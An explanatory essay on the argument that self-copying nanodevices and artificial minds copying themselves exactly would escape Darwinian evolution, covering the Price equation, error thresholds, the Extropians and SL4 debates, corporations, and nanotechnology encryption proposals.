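# The copying-fidelity argument that designed minds and nanodevices would escape Darwinian evolution

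## What does evolution by natural selection require?

The copying-fidelity argument holds that machines and artificial minds that copy themselves exactly would not undergo Darwinian evolution, even while they multiplied and competed for resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, made the argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a November 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. His main example was a nanodevice, a molecular-sized machine that builds more machines like itself from encrypted instructions. In January 2004, members of a mailing list had argued similarly about superintelligences, minds far more capable than any human's, and added that deliberate design improves things much faster than selection does.

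Several recent writers, discussed in Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), worry that selection among AI systems could favour traits that harm people. This worry is much weaker if exact copying prevents selection from building up such traits. Whether it does depends on what natural selection requires, which biologists have worked out in some mathematical detail.

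Natural selection acts on replicators, which are things that copy themselves or that something else copies, producing copies that resemble the original. Bacteria and genes are both replicators. If the replicators in a population differ in ways their descendants inherit (heritable variation), and those differences affect how many copies each one leaves, the make-up of the population changes from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky accepted this but complained that people stop there, without asking how large the change is.

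### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory in London, found a formula for the size of the shift. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it like this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, such as its length, its speed, or 1 if it carries a certain gene and 0 if it doesn't. The population average of z is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average between parents and offspring. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies an individual leaves divided by the population's average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of w times z over all parents minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when individuals with a high z leave more copies than the rest. Δz, without the bar, is the difference in z between an individual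 and its own offspring, and E means the average over all parents.

Cov(w, z) is the selection term, and E(w Δz) is the transmission term, which covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring, including copying errors.

Take ten parents of two types.

| Type | Parents | Trait z | Copies each parent leaves | Relative fitness w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

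The parents leave 20 offspring, 15 of them A, so the average of z rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. The selection term is also 0.25, which is the average of w times z (0.75) minus the product of their averages (1 × 0.5). The transmission term is zero because copying was exact.

If three of the 15 copies of A come out as B by mistake, the offspring of A parents average 0.8 instead of 1. Δz is then −0.2 for the A parents, and the transmission term is half of 1.5 × −0.2, or −0.15. The average rises by only 0.10, to 12 in 20. With five faulty copies out of 15, the transmission term reaches −0.25 and cancels the selection term, so type A does not become more common even though its parents leave three times as many offspring as type B parents.

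The equation follows from the definitions alone, without biological assumptions, and some critics hold this against it. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner quotes, compared it to the footballer's advice that you win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing on its own but defends it as a general definition of selection. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) discusses a limitation that matters more here. In its abstract form, the equation covers one step from one population to the next and does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. A claim about thousands of generations therefore needs further assumptions about how fitness and copying errors behave over that time.

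Yudkowsky's post gives only the covariance term of the equation and mentions in passing that a trait that is not straightforwardly heritable needs a correction term. The covariance term alone is correct when copying is exact.

### Why covariance and not correlation

Price showed that the selection term in his equation equals the variance of a trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait (how much relative fitness rises per unit of the trait). Selection may therefore hardly change the average of a trait that varies little, even if the trait predicts reproduction perfectly. If the variance is zero, the selection term is zero.

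When a trait's variance is small, selection changes its average only slightly. If the ten parents leave the same 3 and 1 copies, but the trait is a length of 50.0009 in type A and 50.0001 in type B, the correlation between length and reproduction is still exactly 1. The covariance, however, is 0.0002, and the average length rises only from 50.0005 to 50.0007. It can never pass 50.0009 unless a longer type appears.

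The same thing happens when the reproductive rates lie close together. Let type A leave 2.00001 copies on average and type B 1.99999, with z back at 1 and 0. The correlation is again 1, but the share of A moves from 0.5 to 0.5000025 in a generation, a hundred-thousandth of the earlier gain. Correlation hides this because it divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both quantities and so throws their size away. (The 2007 post describes correlation as covariance divided by variance, which is really the formula for the slope. Its point survives the slip.)

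### Selection without copying errors

If the trait z is fitness itself and copying is exact, the Price equation becomes a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1930 called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris derives this version, which states that if f is the number of copies an individual leaves, the average of f rises in each generation by the variance of f divided by its average.

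In the example the average starts at 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5, to 2.5. In the next generation the variance has fallen to 0.75 and the gain is 0.3, and in the one after that the gain is 0.13. The average approaches 3, the fitness of type A. Variance can't be negative, so without copying errors average fitness never falls, but each gain uses up some of the variation that the next one depends on. Harris states that the population ends up consisting of the fittest type or types that were present at the start.

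This is one-step selection, the spread of the best type already present. It can change a population drastically, as when an infection is treated and the few bacteria that were already resistant take over, but it can't produce new types. Eyes and immune systems came from cumulative selection, in which each adaptation builds on earlier ones over many generations. Cumulative selection requires new types to keep arising.

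### How often a better type takes hold, and how fast

A new type usually begins as a single individual, and most beneficial mutations vanish within a few generations because their one or two carriers happen to leave no offspring. Suppose a mutant leaves 1 + s copies on average where others leave one, and let p be the chance that its line never dies out. The line fails only if the lines of all its copies fail. When the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent chance events), this gives

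1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p)

and for small s the solution is p ≈ 2s. A mutation with an advantage of 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading, the figure that Yudkowsky uses in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a post from earlier the same month. Solving the equation exactly gives 5.8%.

*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested the rule with 200,000 simulations for each value of s, each starting with a single variant in a population of 250,000. The results followed the 2s line at small advantages and fell below it at larger ones. The 2 in the formula also depends on how much luck affects reproduction. In the more general version, which *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* attributes to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, the chance is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. Replicators that all made nearly the same number of copies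 would therefore lose fewer beneficial mutations to chance.

If the mutation does take hold, its spread takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations, where N is the size of the population. The ratio of mutants to non-mutants grows by a factor of roughly e^s per generation, and it has to climb from about 1/N, when there is one mutant, to about N, when there is one non-mutant left. For N = 100,000 and s = 0.03 that comes to 768 generations. The population size matters little, since it enters only through its logarithm: with 500,000 individuals the figure is 875.

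The formula somewhat overestimates the time. A mutant line that survives its risky early phase has usually grown faster than average during it, so it effectively starts from a size of about 1/s instead of one. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives 2 ln(sN)/s as the better estimate when s is small. In the same case, this comes to 534 generations instead of 768, a difference that doesn't affect the copying-fidelity argument.

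When s falls to around 1/N, chance affects who leaves copies more than selection does, and neither formula is of much use. In a population of 100,000, that is an advantage of one part in 100,000, about what type A had when it left 2.00001 copies against 1.99999.

A beneficial mutation takes time to arise as well as to spread. Yudkowsky takes the error rate of DNA as 10^-8 per base (one letter of the genetic text) per generation. In a population of a million, a given base then changes about once in a hundred generations, and a change that gives a 3% advantage will still fail to spread about 16 times out of 17. A successful change therefore typically takes well over a thousand generations to appear. Adaptations with several parts take even longer, because a part that is useful only alongside another can't spread easily until the other is common. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5% advantage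 to individuals that already have gene A. When only one individual in a hundred has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand.

### Too many errors and too few

Copying fidelity is how exactly a copy reproduces its original, measured in errors per unit copied. Errors create new types, but in the worked example they also reduced type A's gains. Each A leaves three copies. If two out of three are faulty, each A leaves on average one intact A, just as each B leaves one B, so type A has no advantage. At higher error rates type A dies out, even though it still leaves the most copies.

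In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked this out for long molecules. Let the best sequence have L units, let the chance of an error be u per unit, and let the best sequence leave σ times as many copies as the others. A copy is intact with probability (1 − u)^L, so the sequence persists only if σ(1 − u)^L is greater than 1. For small u that means

L < ln(σ) / u

Biologists call this limit the error threshold. In the example in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024), with σ = 2 and one error per hundred units, the limit falls between 69 and 70 units. Past the threshold, the best sequence disappears and the population drifts among possible sequences, as *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* describes. Mutations destroy earlier adaptations faster than selection can restore them. Early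 life must have faced this problem, since accurate copying needs elaborate proteins, and the instructions for those proteins are too long for an inaccurate copier to preserve. The usual name for this problem is Eigen's paradox (*Hypercycle*).

*Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns that the simple formula holds only when there is one best sequence and every departure from it is equally bad. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, by the usual estimates, only one to a few genome copies in a thousand contain a new error. At three in a thousand, the best type needs an advantage of just 0.3% to hold its place. In humans, at 10^-8 errors per base, a genome of three billion bases picks up about 30 errors each time it passes to a child. A child gets two genomes and so about 60 errors. With 60 errors, Eigen's formula would require the best human genotype to leave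 some 10^26 times as many children as the rest. It doesn't need to, because most of those changes make little or no difference, so only a few count as errors in Eigen's sense.

With no copying errors at all, as in Fisher's case, the best type present takes over and adaptation stops. Adaptive evolution needs copying that is accurate enough to preserve what selection has gained but still makes enough errors to supply new variants. This is why the conditions listed at the end of Yudkowsky's post include both high-fidelity heredity and variation.

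The lower edge of this range also depends on how many copies are made, because the supply of new types is the number of errors per copy times the number of copies. A billion *E. coli*, each with a 0.3% chance of a faulty copy, produce about three million new mutants in one generation. Copying is perfect in practice only if the chance of an error in a whole copy is well below one divided by the number of copies that will ever be made.

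## What did the 2007 post argue, and how did the argument come to cover minds?

Yudkowsky had been arguing about evolution and artificial minds for nine years before he wrote about nanodevices. The dispute began on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In September 1998 the list spent two weeks discussing the Singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's prediction that machines smarter than people would change the world in ways people could not foresee. The economist Robin Hanson organised the discussion and introduced it in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998).

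### Would AIs have genes?

Yudkowsky expected the change to come from a seed AI, a program that improves its own design. Hanson doubted that such a program would improve suddenly, because human intelligence has grown through many small steps. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, answered that human history is a poor guide. Evolution ("B") was improving human minds ("A"), but a seed AI would be "C" improving "C", and he thought its progress would look quite different.

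Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that AIs would face evolutionary selection just as humans have. By an AI's genes he meant whatever codes for its structure. Some structures will reproduce more than others, so later AIs will carry more of those structures' genes. He allowed that this evolution might be Lamarckian, with individuals passing on changes they acquire during their lives. Human culture already works that way, he argued, since adults can choose to change what they teach the young. He concluded that self-improvement was not new and did not exempt anyone from evolution.

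Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, objected the same day that "Lamarckian evolution" of a single entity would cover every kind of improvement. An AI that neither reproduces nor mutates at random isn't evolving in the biological sense. He expected to use evolving processes inside an AI, but only small ones, to leave room for a large breeding population. He thought it implausible that anyone would have the computing power to breed a thousand seed AIs before having enough to build one that improved itself.

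Hanson was describing a population of AIs in which some leave more copies than others, while Yudkowsky was describing one AI that rewrites itself, and selection requires more than one individual. Yudkowsky's point about random mutation is weaker, because the selection term in the Price equation depends on how individuals differ and how much they reproduce, whatever caused the differences. AIs that differed by design could still undergo selection if they reproduced.

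John Clark, another participant, thought AI evolution would be fast because it would all be Lamarckian. Hanson (1998) agreed the next day that it would be faster, all else equal, but said they were arguing about how much faster and whether all else is equal.

### Leitl's brush fire

In late 1998, people on the list discussed what would happen after a Singularity. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, expected a variety of survival strategies, since whatever survives passes on its information. Yudkowsky doubted that evolution was compatible with a singleton, a single power that controls everything within its reach. Evolution requires individuals to differ in their chances of survival, and they might not differ if intelligence settled every outcome. Every civilisation that passed through a Singularity might do the same thing, such as expanding in all directions at the speed of light. All of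 them would then have the same relative fitness, so the covariance of fitness with any trait would be zero. Inside such a civilisation, an evolving process would have to work against the superintelligence or act on features that the superintelligence didn't care about.

Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, asked Yudkowsky to support this claim. He pointed out that humans are intelligent but don't control bacteria, flies or cockroaches. He also thought a civilisation of identical copies would be extremely unstable, because some part of one copy might go wrong by chance and spread rapidly through the rest.

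In his answer, Yudkowsky explained how his assumptions differed from Leitl's. Leitl expected many competing entities with conflicting goals, thought evolution was the best way to make things robust, and considered designed things fragile however intelligent the designer. Yudkowsky thought evolution was the best that could be done without intelligence, and he attributed the fragility of human designs to human limits, such as slowness and the inability to attend to many things at once. He also believed that there were objective moral values and that sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on them, leaving nothing to compete over. He later gave up that belief, and his arguments of 2004 and 2007 don't depend on it.

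He answered the brush-fire objection by claiming that the complexity of the harmful processes errors can produce grows only as the logarithm of the available computing power, so defences need to grow only as fast. He gave no derivation, but random search does behave this way. A particular sequence of b bits turns up by chance about once in 2^b attempts, so N attempts can be expected to find a sequence of about log₂ N bits. That is about 100 bits for 10^30 attempts, and a thousand times as many attempts add only about 10 more.

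The calculation assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. If a partly successful error survives and multiplies, later errors can build on it, and the bits add up over generations. Yudkowsky described Leitl's fear as a slide towards Tierra, a computer simulation by the biologist Thomas Ray in which parasites evolved among self-copying programs. The logarithm offers protection only if the defences remove faulty processes before they multiply much.

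### Perfect copying by choice

In September 2000, Leitl was still defending evolution, calling it a safe bet that beings of the future would copy themselves imperfectly while competing for limited resources. Samantha Atkins denied that imperfect copying was inevitable. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, imagined that such beings could make their replication "as perfect as desired and as mutable as desired", so that they or their designers could set the copying fidelity. But she conceded that AIs might well compete for room to run, since they could copy themselves at the speed of computers but would gather matter and energy far more slowly.

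In July 2003 Robert Bradbury suggested on the Extropians list that advanced civilisations would direct their own evolution and so escape the ordinary kind. Hanson (2003) answered that genes already direct evolution to some extent. They determine whether a creature reproduces sexually, which partners it prefers and, in some species, whether its mutation rate rises under stress. The genes of a Lamarckian creature would determine how it changed its own genes. He argued that, given enough variation, selection would still shape all these creatures. The only exception he saw was a single power that controlled all life on Earth and decided who lived and died, and even that power might have to compete with others elsewhere in the universe.

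Hanson's condition, enough variation, is what a designer could remove by choosing perfect copying. Neither he nor Bradbury discussed that possibility in the exchange.

### Metzger and gravitation

In January 2004 the dispute moved to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded to discuss minds far beyond the human level. Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, had written there that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". He argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that limited resources were only one of seven conditions. In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, Metzger (2004) quoted the conditions and answered them one at a time.

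| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | None needed, since this was part of his own claim |
| Frequent death, which frees up resources | Many single-celled species have no fixed lifespan and still evolve; death will stay frequent when less prepared entities meet better prepared ones |
| Several competing types with heritable characteristics | Any change produces competing types |
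| Substantial variation in those characteristics | Variation grows with time, and a little is enough to begin with; different experiences can supply it |
| Substantial variation in reproductive fitness | Slight advantages add up, like compound interest |
| Correlation between the characteristics and fitness | Crucial for DNA, but less so for entities that design their descendants |
| Many generations | Breeders have changed animals astonishingly in six to twelve generations |

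When all seven held, Yudkowsky had written, there would be "a noticeable amount of selection pressure".

In his reply about death, Metzger confuses dying of old age with dying at all. Bacteria don't die of old age, but they starve, dry out and get eaten in enormous numbers, and those deaths make room for new bacteria. His second answer, that death will stay common in a competitive future, is more relevant, but it depends on the future containing many separate competitors, which Yudkowsky had doubted in 1998.

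The comparison with compound interest is correct but ignores how long compounding takes. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 0.1% advantage needs about 23,000 generations to spread, compared with 768 for a 3% advantage. The mutation with the smaller advantage also has only about a 0.2% chance of becoming established. A small advantage is enough only if there are very many generations, so Metzger can't dismiss both conditions at once.

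His example of rapid change was a set of Russian experiments on domesticating wild animals, the best known being Dmitri Belyaev's work with silver foxes. Belyaev let only the tamest animals breed, and the foxes became noticeably friendlier within a few generations. But his selection acted mostly on variation the foxes already carried, so the experiment shows that strong selection can change a population quickly, not that it could produce a new organ in a dozen generations.

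Metzger seems not to have noticed how much he conceded about correlation. If entities design their descendants, a trait can become more common simply because the designers want it. Such a change between parent and offspring falls under the transmission term of the Price equation, and selection may have little to do with it.

Yudkowsky had added that selection requires variation and uses it up. Metzger replied that he saw billions of species. Both statements are true, because mutation keeps replacing the variation that selection removes. Whether mutation would do so among superintelligences depends on how accurately they copy themselves, which neither man raised in the exchange.

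Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that intelligence is "a vastly faster optimization process" than selection. Metzger didn't dispute that it was faster. He expected intelligence to guide much of the design of the future, but he also expected competition and scarcity to keep selecting among the results, as he thought they already did among companies, societies and investment strategies.

### From psychic powers to a list of seven conditions

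Almost four years later, on 17 November 2007, Yudkowsky opened *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* with Metzger's words about gravitation. He objected that Metzger's reasoning was qualitative, predicting that there would be selection pressure but not how much.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with psychic powers. Even if someone were born with them, the mutation would have almost no chance of spreading if it were useful only now and then, and a complex ability needs many mutations to spread in succession. He concluded that if psychic powers had evolved, everyone would be using them all the time. A commenter pointed out that an ability can also be a by-product, as higher mathematics is a by-product of a brain that evolved for other purposes. This is a fair objection, and it limits the rule to abilities that evolved because they were useful.

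Yudkowsky then turned to the Price equation and stressed the word "relative" in relative fitness. He imagined a "Frodo gene", named after the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because the rescue benefits those who lack it just as much. In the example of the ten parents, if one of the A parents did something that doubled everybody's offspring, type A would leave six copies each and type B two, and the relative fitnesses would still be 1.5 and 0.5.

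It follows from the equation, he argued, that neither limited resources nor replication is enough for evolution, and that even competition between replicating things is not enough. It also matters how long inheritance preserves the results of selection. After working through corporations and nanodevices, he ended with a list of what is enough:

- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
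- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between characteristics and reproduction
- high-fidelity inheritance of characteristics over a long range
- frequent birth of a significant fraction of the breeding population
- all of this remaining true through many iterations

Where all seven hold, he wrote, there will be significant cumulative selection pressure, enough to produce complex adaptations.

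Most of the conditions in the 2007 list come from 2004. The 2007 list drops limited resources, adds high-fidelity inheritance, and replaces frequent death with frequent birth, which amounts to the same thing in a population of constant size. In 2004 the conditions were supposed to decide whether there would be noticeable selection pressure, but in 2007 they are about complex adaptations, such as eyes. The later claim is easier to defend, because a population can change noticeably without producing anything complex.

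Yudkowsky's list, as worded, describes what happens when all the conditions hold. To conclude that corporations and nanodevices won't evolve, he also needs the converse, that complex adaptations don't arise when a condition fails. His examples support this well for inheritance and for the number of generations. They support it less well for the word "substantial", since Metzger's compound interest can make up for small differences in reproduction given enough time. In practice the conditions trade off against each other, and the outcome depends on their combined effect.

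One commenter admitted that some of their earlier statements had been too absolute but warned that it might be extremely difficult to prevent these conditions.

### Do corporations evolve?

Metzger had named companies among the things that evolve, and Yudkowsky used corporations as his first test. By Metzger's standard they should evolve, because they compete, have limited resources, sometimes die, and occasionally spin off new companies.

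Yudkowsky's main objection was that a spin-off doesn't resemble its parent closely enough. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leading officers, and a chief executive can't split in two as a bacterium does. The parent influences the spin-off somewhat, but that influence fades. He wrote that if companies no longer resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can't accumulate for more than four generations, because any earlier effects have blurred away.

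A simple model shows why. Suppose that selection improves the average company by one unit per generation, and that spin-offs keep a fraction h of all the improvement so far and lose the rest. After one generation the total is h, after two it is h + h², and in the long run it approaches

h / (1 − h)

With h = 0.8, the total goes 0.8, 1.44, 1.95 and so on but never passes 4, so even a thousand generations of selection would leave the companies at most four units better than they started. If h were 0.5, the limit would be one unit. For a base of DNA, h is 0.99999999 and the limit is about 100 million units.

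DNA can do this because it is digital. Each position holds one of four letters, and the copying machinery always produces one of those four, so slight disturbances don't build up from copy to copy. A company's character has no such fixed set of states to return to. Because DNA preserves information for so long, one gene can spread over hundreds of generations and still be there when another gene that depends on it appears.

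Corporations have also had few generations. Yudkowsky estimated that even if they copied themselves as faithfully as DNA, they would be at most ten generations into the RNA World, a hypothetical early stage of life before DNA. A mutation with a 3% advantage would hardly have begun to spread.

He accepted that bankruptcy removes incompetent corporations and makes the survivors look more competent on average. He called this a "once-off winnowing" and compared it to the night sky, where stars that explode soon after forming are harder to find than stars that last. This doesn't mean stars are evolving towards longer lives, because a star that happens to burn longer doesn't pass that feature on to other stars. One commenter asked whether stars do inherit something, since new ones form partly out of heavier elements from old ones. They do, but a new star draws on the mixed debris of many, and the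 longest-lived stars are the last to contribute any, so the inheritance doesn't favour long life.

### Where the complexity of a company comes from

Corporations do have complicated features, such as accounting systems and supply chains, which Yudkowsky attributed to human intelligence. He explained this in terms of bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so a feature that takes 300 bits to specify is one choice out of 2^300. He compared this with Einstein's discovery of general relativity, where nearly all the evidence went into singling out that equation from all the possible ones. Once Einstein was seriously considering it, confirming it took very little evidence, since going from even odds to 99.9% takes about 10 bits.

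In biology, mutations are random, so selection has to supply all the bits over a great many generations. In business, people propose designs that already contain a thousand bits of planning, and selection by bankruptcy adds a handful more. If only one company in 32 survived, selection would supply five bits. Ten such generations, with perfect inheritance, would supply 50, well short of the hundreds that Yudkowsky thought a complex feature requires.

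This claim is about how much each process contributes to the result, and it allows for selection. Design's estimated share would be lower if managers often chose practices without understanding why they worked, leaving bankruptcy to eliminate the bad ones. Yudkowsky offered no data on how often managers do this, but even if it were common, the number of generations would limit what selection could contribute.

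### Business plans, practices and documents

Several commenters argued that Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong replicator. One cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan, broadly defined, as the unit of selection rather than the corporation. The commenter believed that business plans met all of Yudkowsky's conditions. Another noted that corporations can copy each other's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction.

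One commenter replied to the point about Beinhocker that the copying must be very loose, since human concepts are notoriously fuzzy from one mind to the next. Another doubted that companies copy good ideas much at all. He cited the statistical quality control methods that W. Edwards Deming and others tried to introduce into American manufacturing from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. Few companies had adopted them even after the United States created a national quality award in 1987.

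Business ideas avoid the shortage of generations, because companies can imitate each other every year without waiting for a spin-off. But in the simple model above, the limit on improvement depends only on h. If each imitation preserves 80% of what made the original successful, even a thousand rounds yield no more than four units of improvement. Beinhocker's version therefore works only if copying is faithful as well as frequent.

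Another commenter replied that corporations also pass on vast quantities of documents, computer programs and other digital resources, which computers copy exactly. The commenter argued that the frequencies of these resources in the population of corporations change over time, so the population evolves in the ordinary biological sense. Someone objected that this was only microevolution, a shift in how common existing things are, and asked where the new body plans were.

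The objection refutes the claim that nothing passes between companies with high fidelity, but it does less to undermine Yudkowsky's conclusion. A program that companies copy exactly can spread, but the copying doesn't improve it, and new versions appear mainly because programmers write them. Selection then acts on designs that people have made, which is roughly the division of labour Yudkowsky described. The commenters didn't settle how many useful changes come from accident or blind trial.

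### Too little fidelity and too much

Yudkowsky argued that corporations don't evolve because they copy too loosely, and then that nanodevices wouldn't evolve because they copy too well. These claims are consistent, though together they can look like an argument that would rule out evolution whatever the facts were. Adaptation needs both lasting inheritance and new variation, and more accurate copying makes inheritance last longer but reduces variation.

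In the model of the spin-offs, selection supplied one unit of improvement per generation. More generally, if it supplies g units, the total can't exceed g × h / (1 − h). Corporations differ considerably, so g may be sizeable, but h is low and the gains soon disappear. For nanodevices with encrypted instructions, h would be practically 1 and the total would have no ceiling. But if every device is a molecular copy of every other, there is almost no variation to select from, so g is close to zero and there is little improvement to preserve.

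The same contrast appears in the Price equation, where the transmission term cancels the effect of selection among corporations, while the selection term is negligible among nanodevices.

The two cases therefore fail different conditions on Yudkowsky's list. Corporations lack high-fidelity inheritance and enough generations. Nanodevices would vary too little in their characteristics and reproduction, and he thought they would also run out of matter after a few generations. More accurate copying would bring corporations closer to evolving, and less accurate copying would do the same for nanodevices, up to a point.

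### How minds come into it

The 2007 post opens with a quotation from Metzger, taken from an argument about superintelligent minds, but Yudkowsky's reply discusses corporations and nanodevices and doesn't mention superintelligence. The idea that Darwinian dynamics are unlikely to apply to superintelligences appeared in the January 2004 exchange and grew out of the 1998 messages. Yudkowsky returned to superintelligences in later writing.

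The claim that intelligence works vastly faster than selection is also from 2004. In 2007 Yudkowsky made a related but different claim, that people supply most of the complexity in corporations. A slow designer could still account for most of a company's features if selection had run for only a few generations, and selection could still have a large effect despite fast design if many designers were competing.

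The conditions that Metzger quoted in 2004 require characteristics to be heritable but don't specify how accurate copying must be. The claim that artificial minds won't evolve because they copy themselves exactly therefore combines the subject of the 2004 exchange with a premise from the 2007 post, although Atkins had suggested something close to it in 2000. Yudkowsky supported the premise with engineering details specific to nanodevices, such as instructions that become nonsense if a single bit changes. The premise needs separate evidence for minds that run as software.

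## Would self-copying nanodevices evolve?

Nobody has yet built a nanodevice of the kind Yudkowsky described, so his argument concerns a design on paper. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote molecular nanotechnology, was still bringing researchers together to look for a reprogrammable tool that could make chosen chemical bonds in large numbers (Foresight Institute, 2023). Such a design could go wrong in the instructions that a device copies or in the body that it builds.

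### How encryption blocks mutation

The device would carry encrypted instructions, much as a cell carries DNA. To reproduce, it copies the encrypted text into its offspring bit by bit. Separately, it decrypts the text and follows it to build the offspring's body. It never builds the offspring by measuring its own body. If an arm slips and leaves out an atom, the offspring has a flawed body but the original text, so it will normally build sound offspring of its own.

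The remaining errors are those in the text of the device's instructions. In an unencrypted text, one flipped bit changes one instruction, and now and then the change makes a slightly better device. Yudkowsky relied on a form of encryption in which one flipped bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. The faulty offspring then carries a random string, which has practically no chance of describing a machine that works.

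Ordinary encryption doesn't always spread an error through the whole text. Some ciphers combine the text with a secret stream of bits, one bit at a time, so an error in one encrypted bit changes only that bit after decryption. Others work on separate blocks of 128 bits, and an error garbles little beyond its own block. The designers would have to choose a method that mixes the entire text together. They wouldn't need to keep the key secret, because the purpose is to spread errors, not to hide the design.

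Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a comment on Drexler's work, states the general principle that evolution happens in the genome and works if workable designs have similar genomes. Encryption of this kind makes their genomes dissimilar. Two devices that differ by one atom would have encrypted texts that differ in about half their bits, so no likely copying error would turn one text into the other.

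### What the nanotechnologists proposed

The idea is older than the 2007 post and dates back at least to March 1991, when Tom Schneider credited it to Ralph Merkle in the newsgroup sci.nanotech. Schneider preferred it to checking each text against several copies. Merkle, a computer scientist known for his work in cryptography, took part in the 1999 workshop that led to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*. So did Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made self-copying nanomachines widely known. The 2000 version of the guidelines recommends that a device carrying full instructions for its own manufacture encrypt them so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". It also discourages mutation outside sealed laboratories.

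The same list also recommends encryption to hinder piracy, and that use does require a secret key. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the most interesting part of the guidelines was the idea of using encryption to defend against hijacking. He wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defence against viruses.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, treat the ability to evolve as a fault that designers should remove, because they want devices to produce the same design in every generation. Merkle had suggested in 1989 leaving out sex, meaning any exchange of instructions between devices, because it contributes so much to evolution in nature. Freitas and Merkle also prefer a blueprint, which describes the parts, to a recipe, which lists the building steps. Mutations in a recipe can have a wide range of effects, since changing an early step can alter the whole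 body and changing a late one may only adjust a detail. The mathematician John von Neumann had chosen a recipe for his theoretical self-copying machine because he wanted it to be able to grow more complex.

Drexler thought that machines would resist evolution even without such precautions. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) summarises his argument that a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates sizeable, uncoordinated changes and stays competitive after each one. Machine parts have to fit together, so changing one usually means changing several. He concluded that building a nanomachine that could evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Yudkowsky had made a related argument, which Freitas and Merkle quote. He argued that organisms descend from a long series of small changes that all worked, so other workable designs lie near them, while a human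 designer can jump straight to a design with no workable neighbours.

This is plausible for changes that add or improve something, but less plausible for changes that only remove something, because a device can lose a part it doesn't need for copying even if no other part changes.

Other proposals leave nothing to mutate. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, the devices contain no blueprint and follow instructions sent from outside. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) also suggests encrypting the broadcast. In a 2004 paper, announced in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that tiny self-copying machines would be inefficient and needlessly complicated, and that factories of fixed nanoscale tools could do the same work. A tool taken out of such a factory would do nothing.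 The 2004 version of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* accordingly advises manufacturers not to use self-replicating machines, and to make any they do build unable to evolve.

### Why not a simple checksum?

A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* asked why each device needed full encryption, which requires decrypting, when a checksum seemed easier. A checksum is a short number calculated from the full instructions and stored with them. The device recalculates the number before building, and a mismatch means the instructions or the stored number have changed. Engineers routinely use checksums to catch accidental errors in files. Freitas and Merkle discuss using a checksum as an activation key. If the number is wrong, construction stops, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

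The reply to the commenter was that a device whose checking mechanism breaks may keep working and copying itself unchecked, whereas one whose decryption mechanism breaks can't read its instructions and builds nothing. The commenter had assumed that a parent building offspring must already have passed its own check, but agreed that the parent's text could change afterwards, which would make the checker a single point of failure.

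A further problem, which neither of them mentioned, is that selection would favour a device that lost its checker, because it would save the time spent on checking and copy itself slightly faster than the others. Selection would not favour losing the decryption mechanism in the same way, because a device could do without it only if it also held a complete unencrypted text, and no single error produces one.

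But encryption protects only against accidental changes. Another commenter pointed out that some computer viruses encrypt themselves to escape detection and deliberately alter their own code after decrypting it. A nanodevice that rewrote its decrypted instructions and encrypted the result could evolve freely.

### Faults that a device passes on

Encrypting the instructions doesn't rule out every inherited change. Yudkowsky called the exception a "prion", after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. In his example, a robot arm fails to grab one carbon atom while building the offspring's arm, and the missing atom makes the offspring's arm fail in the same way when it builds the next one. This transmissible assembly error passes from one generation to the next although the instructions never change. Freitas and Merkle had already quoted Phoenix on the possibility, which he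 called physical mutation, and Yudkowsky on a lever arm that reproduces its own defect.

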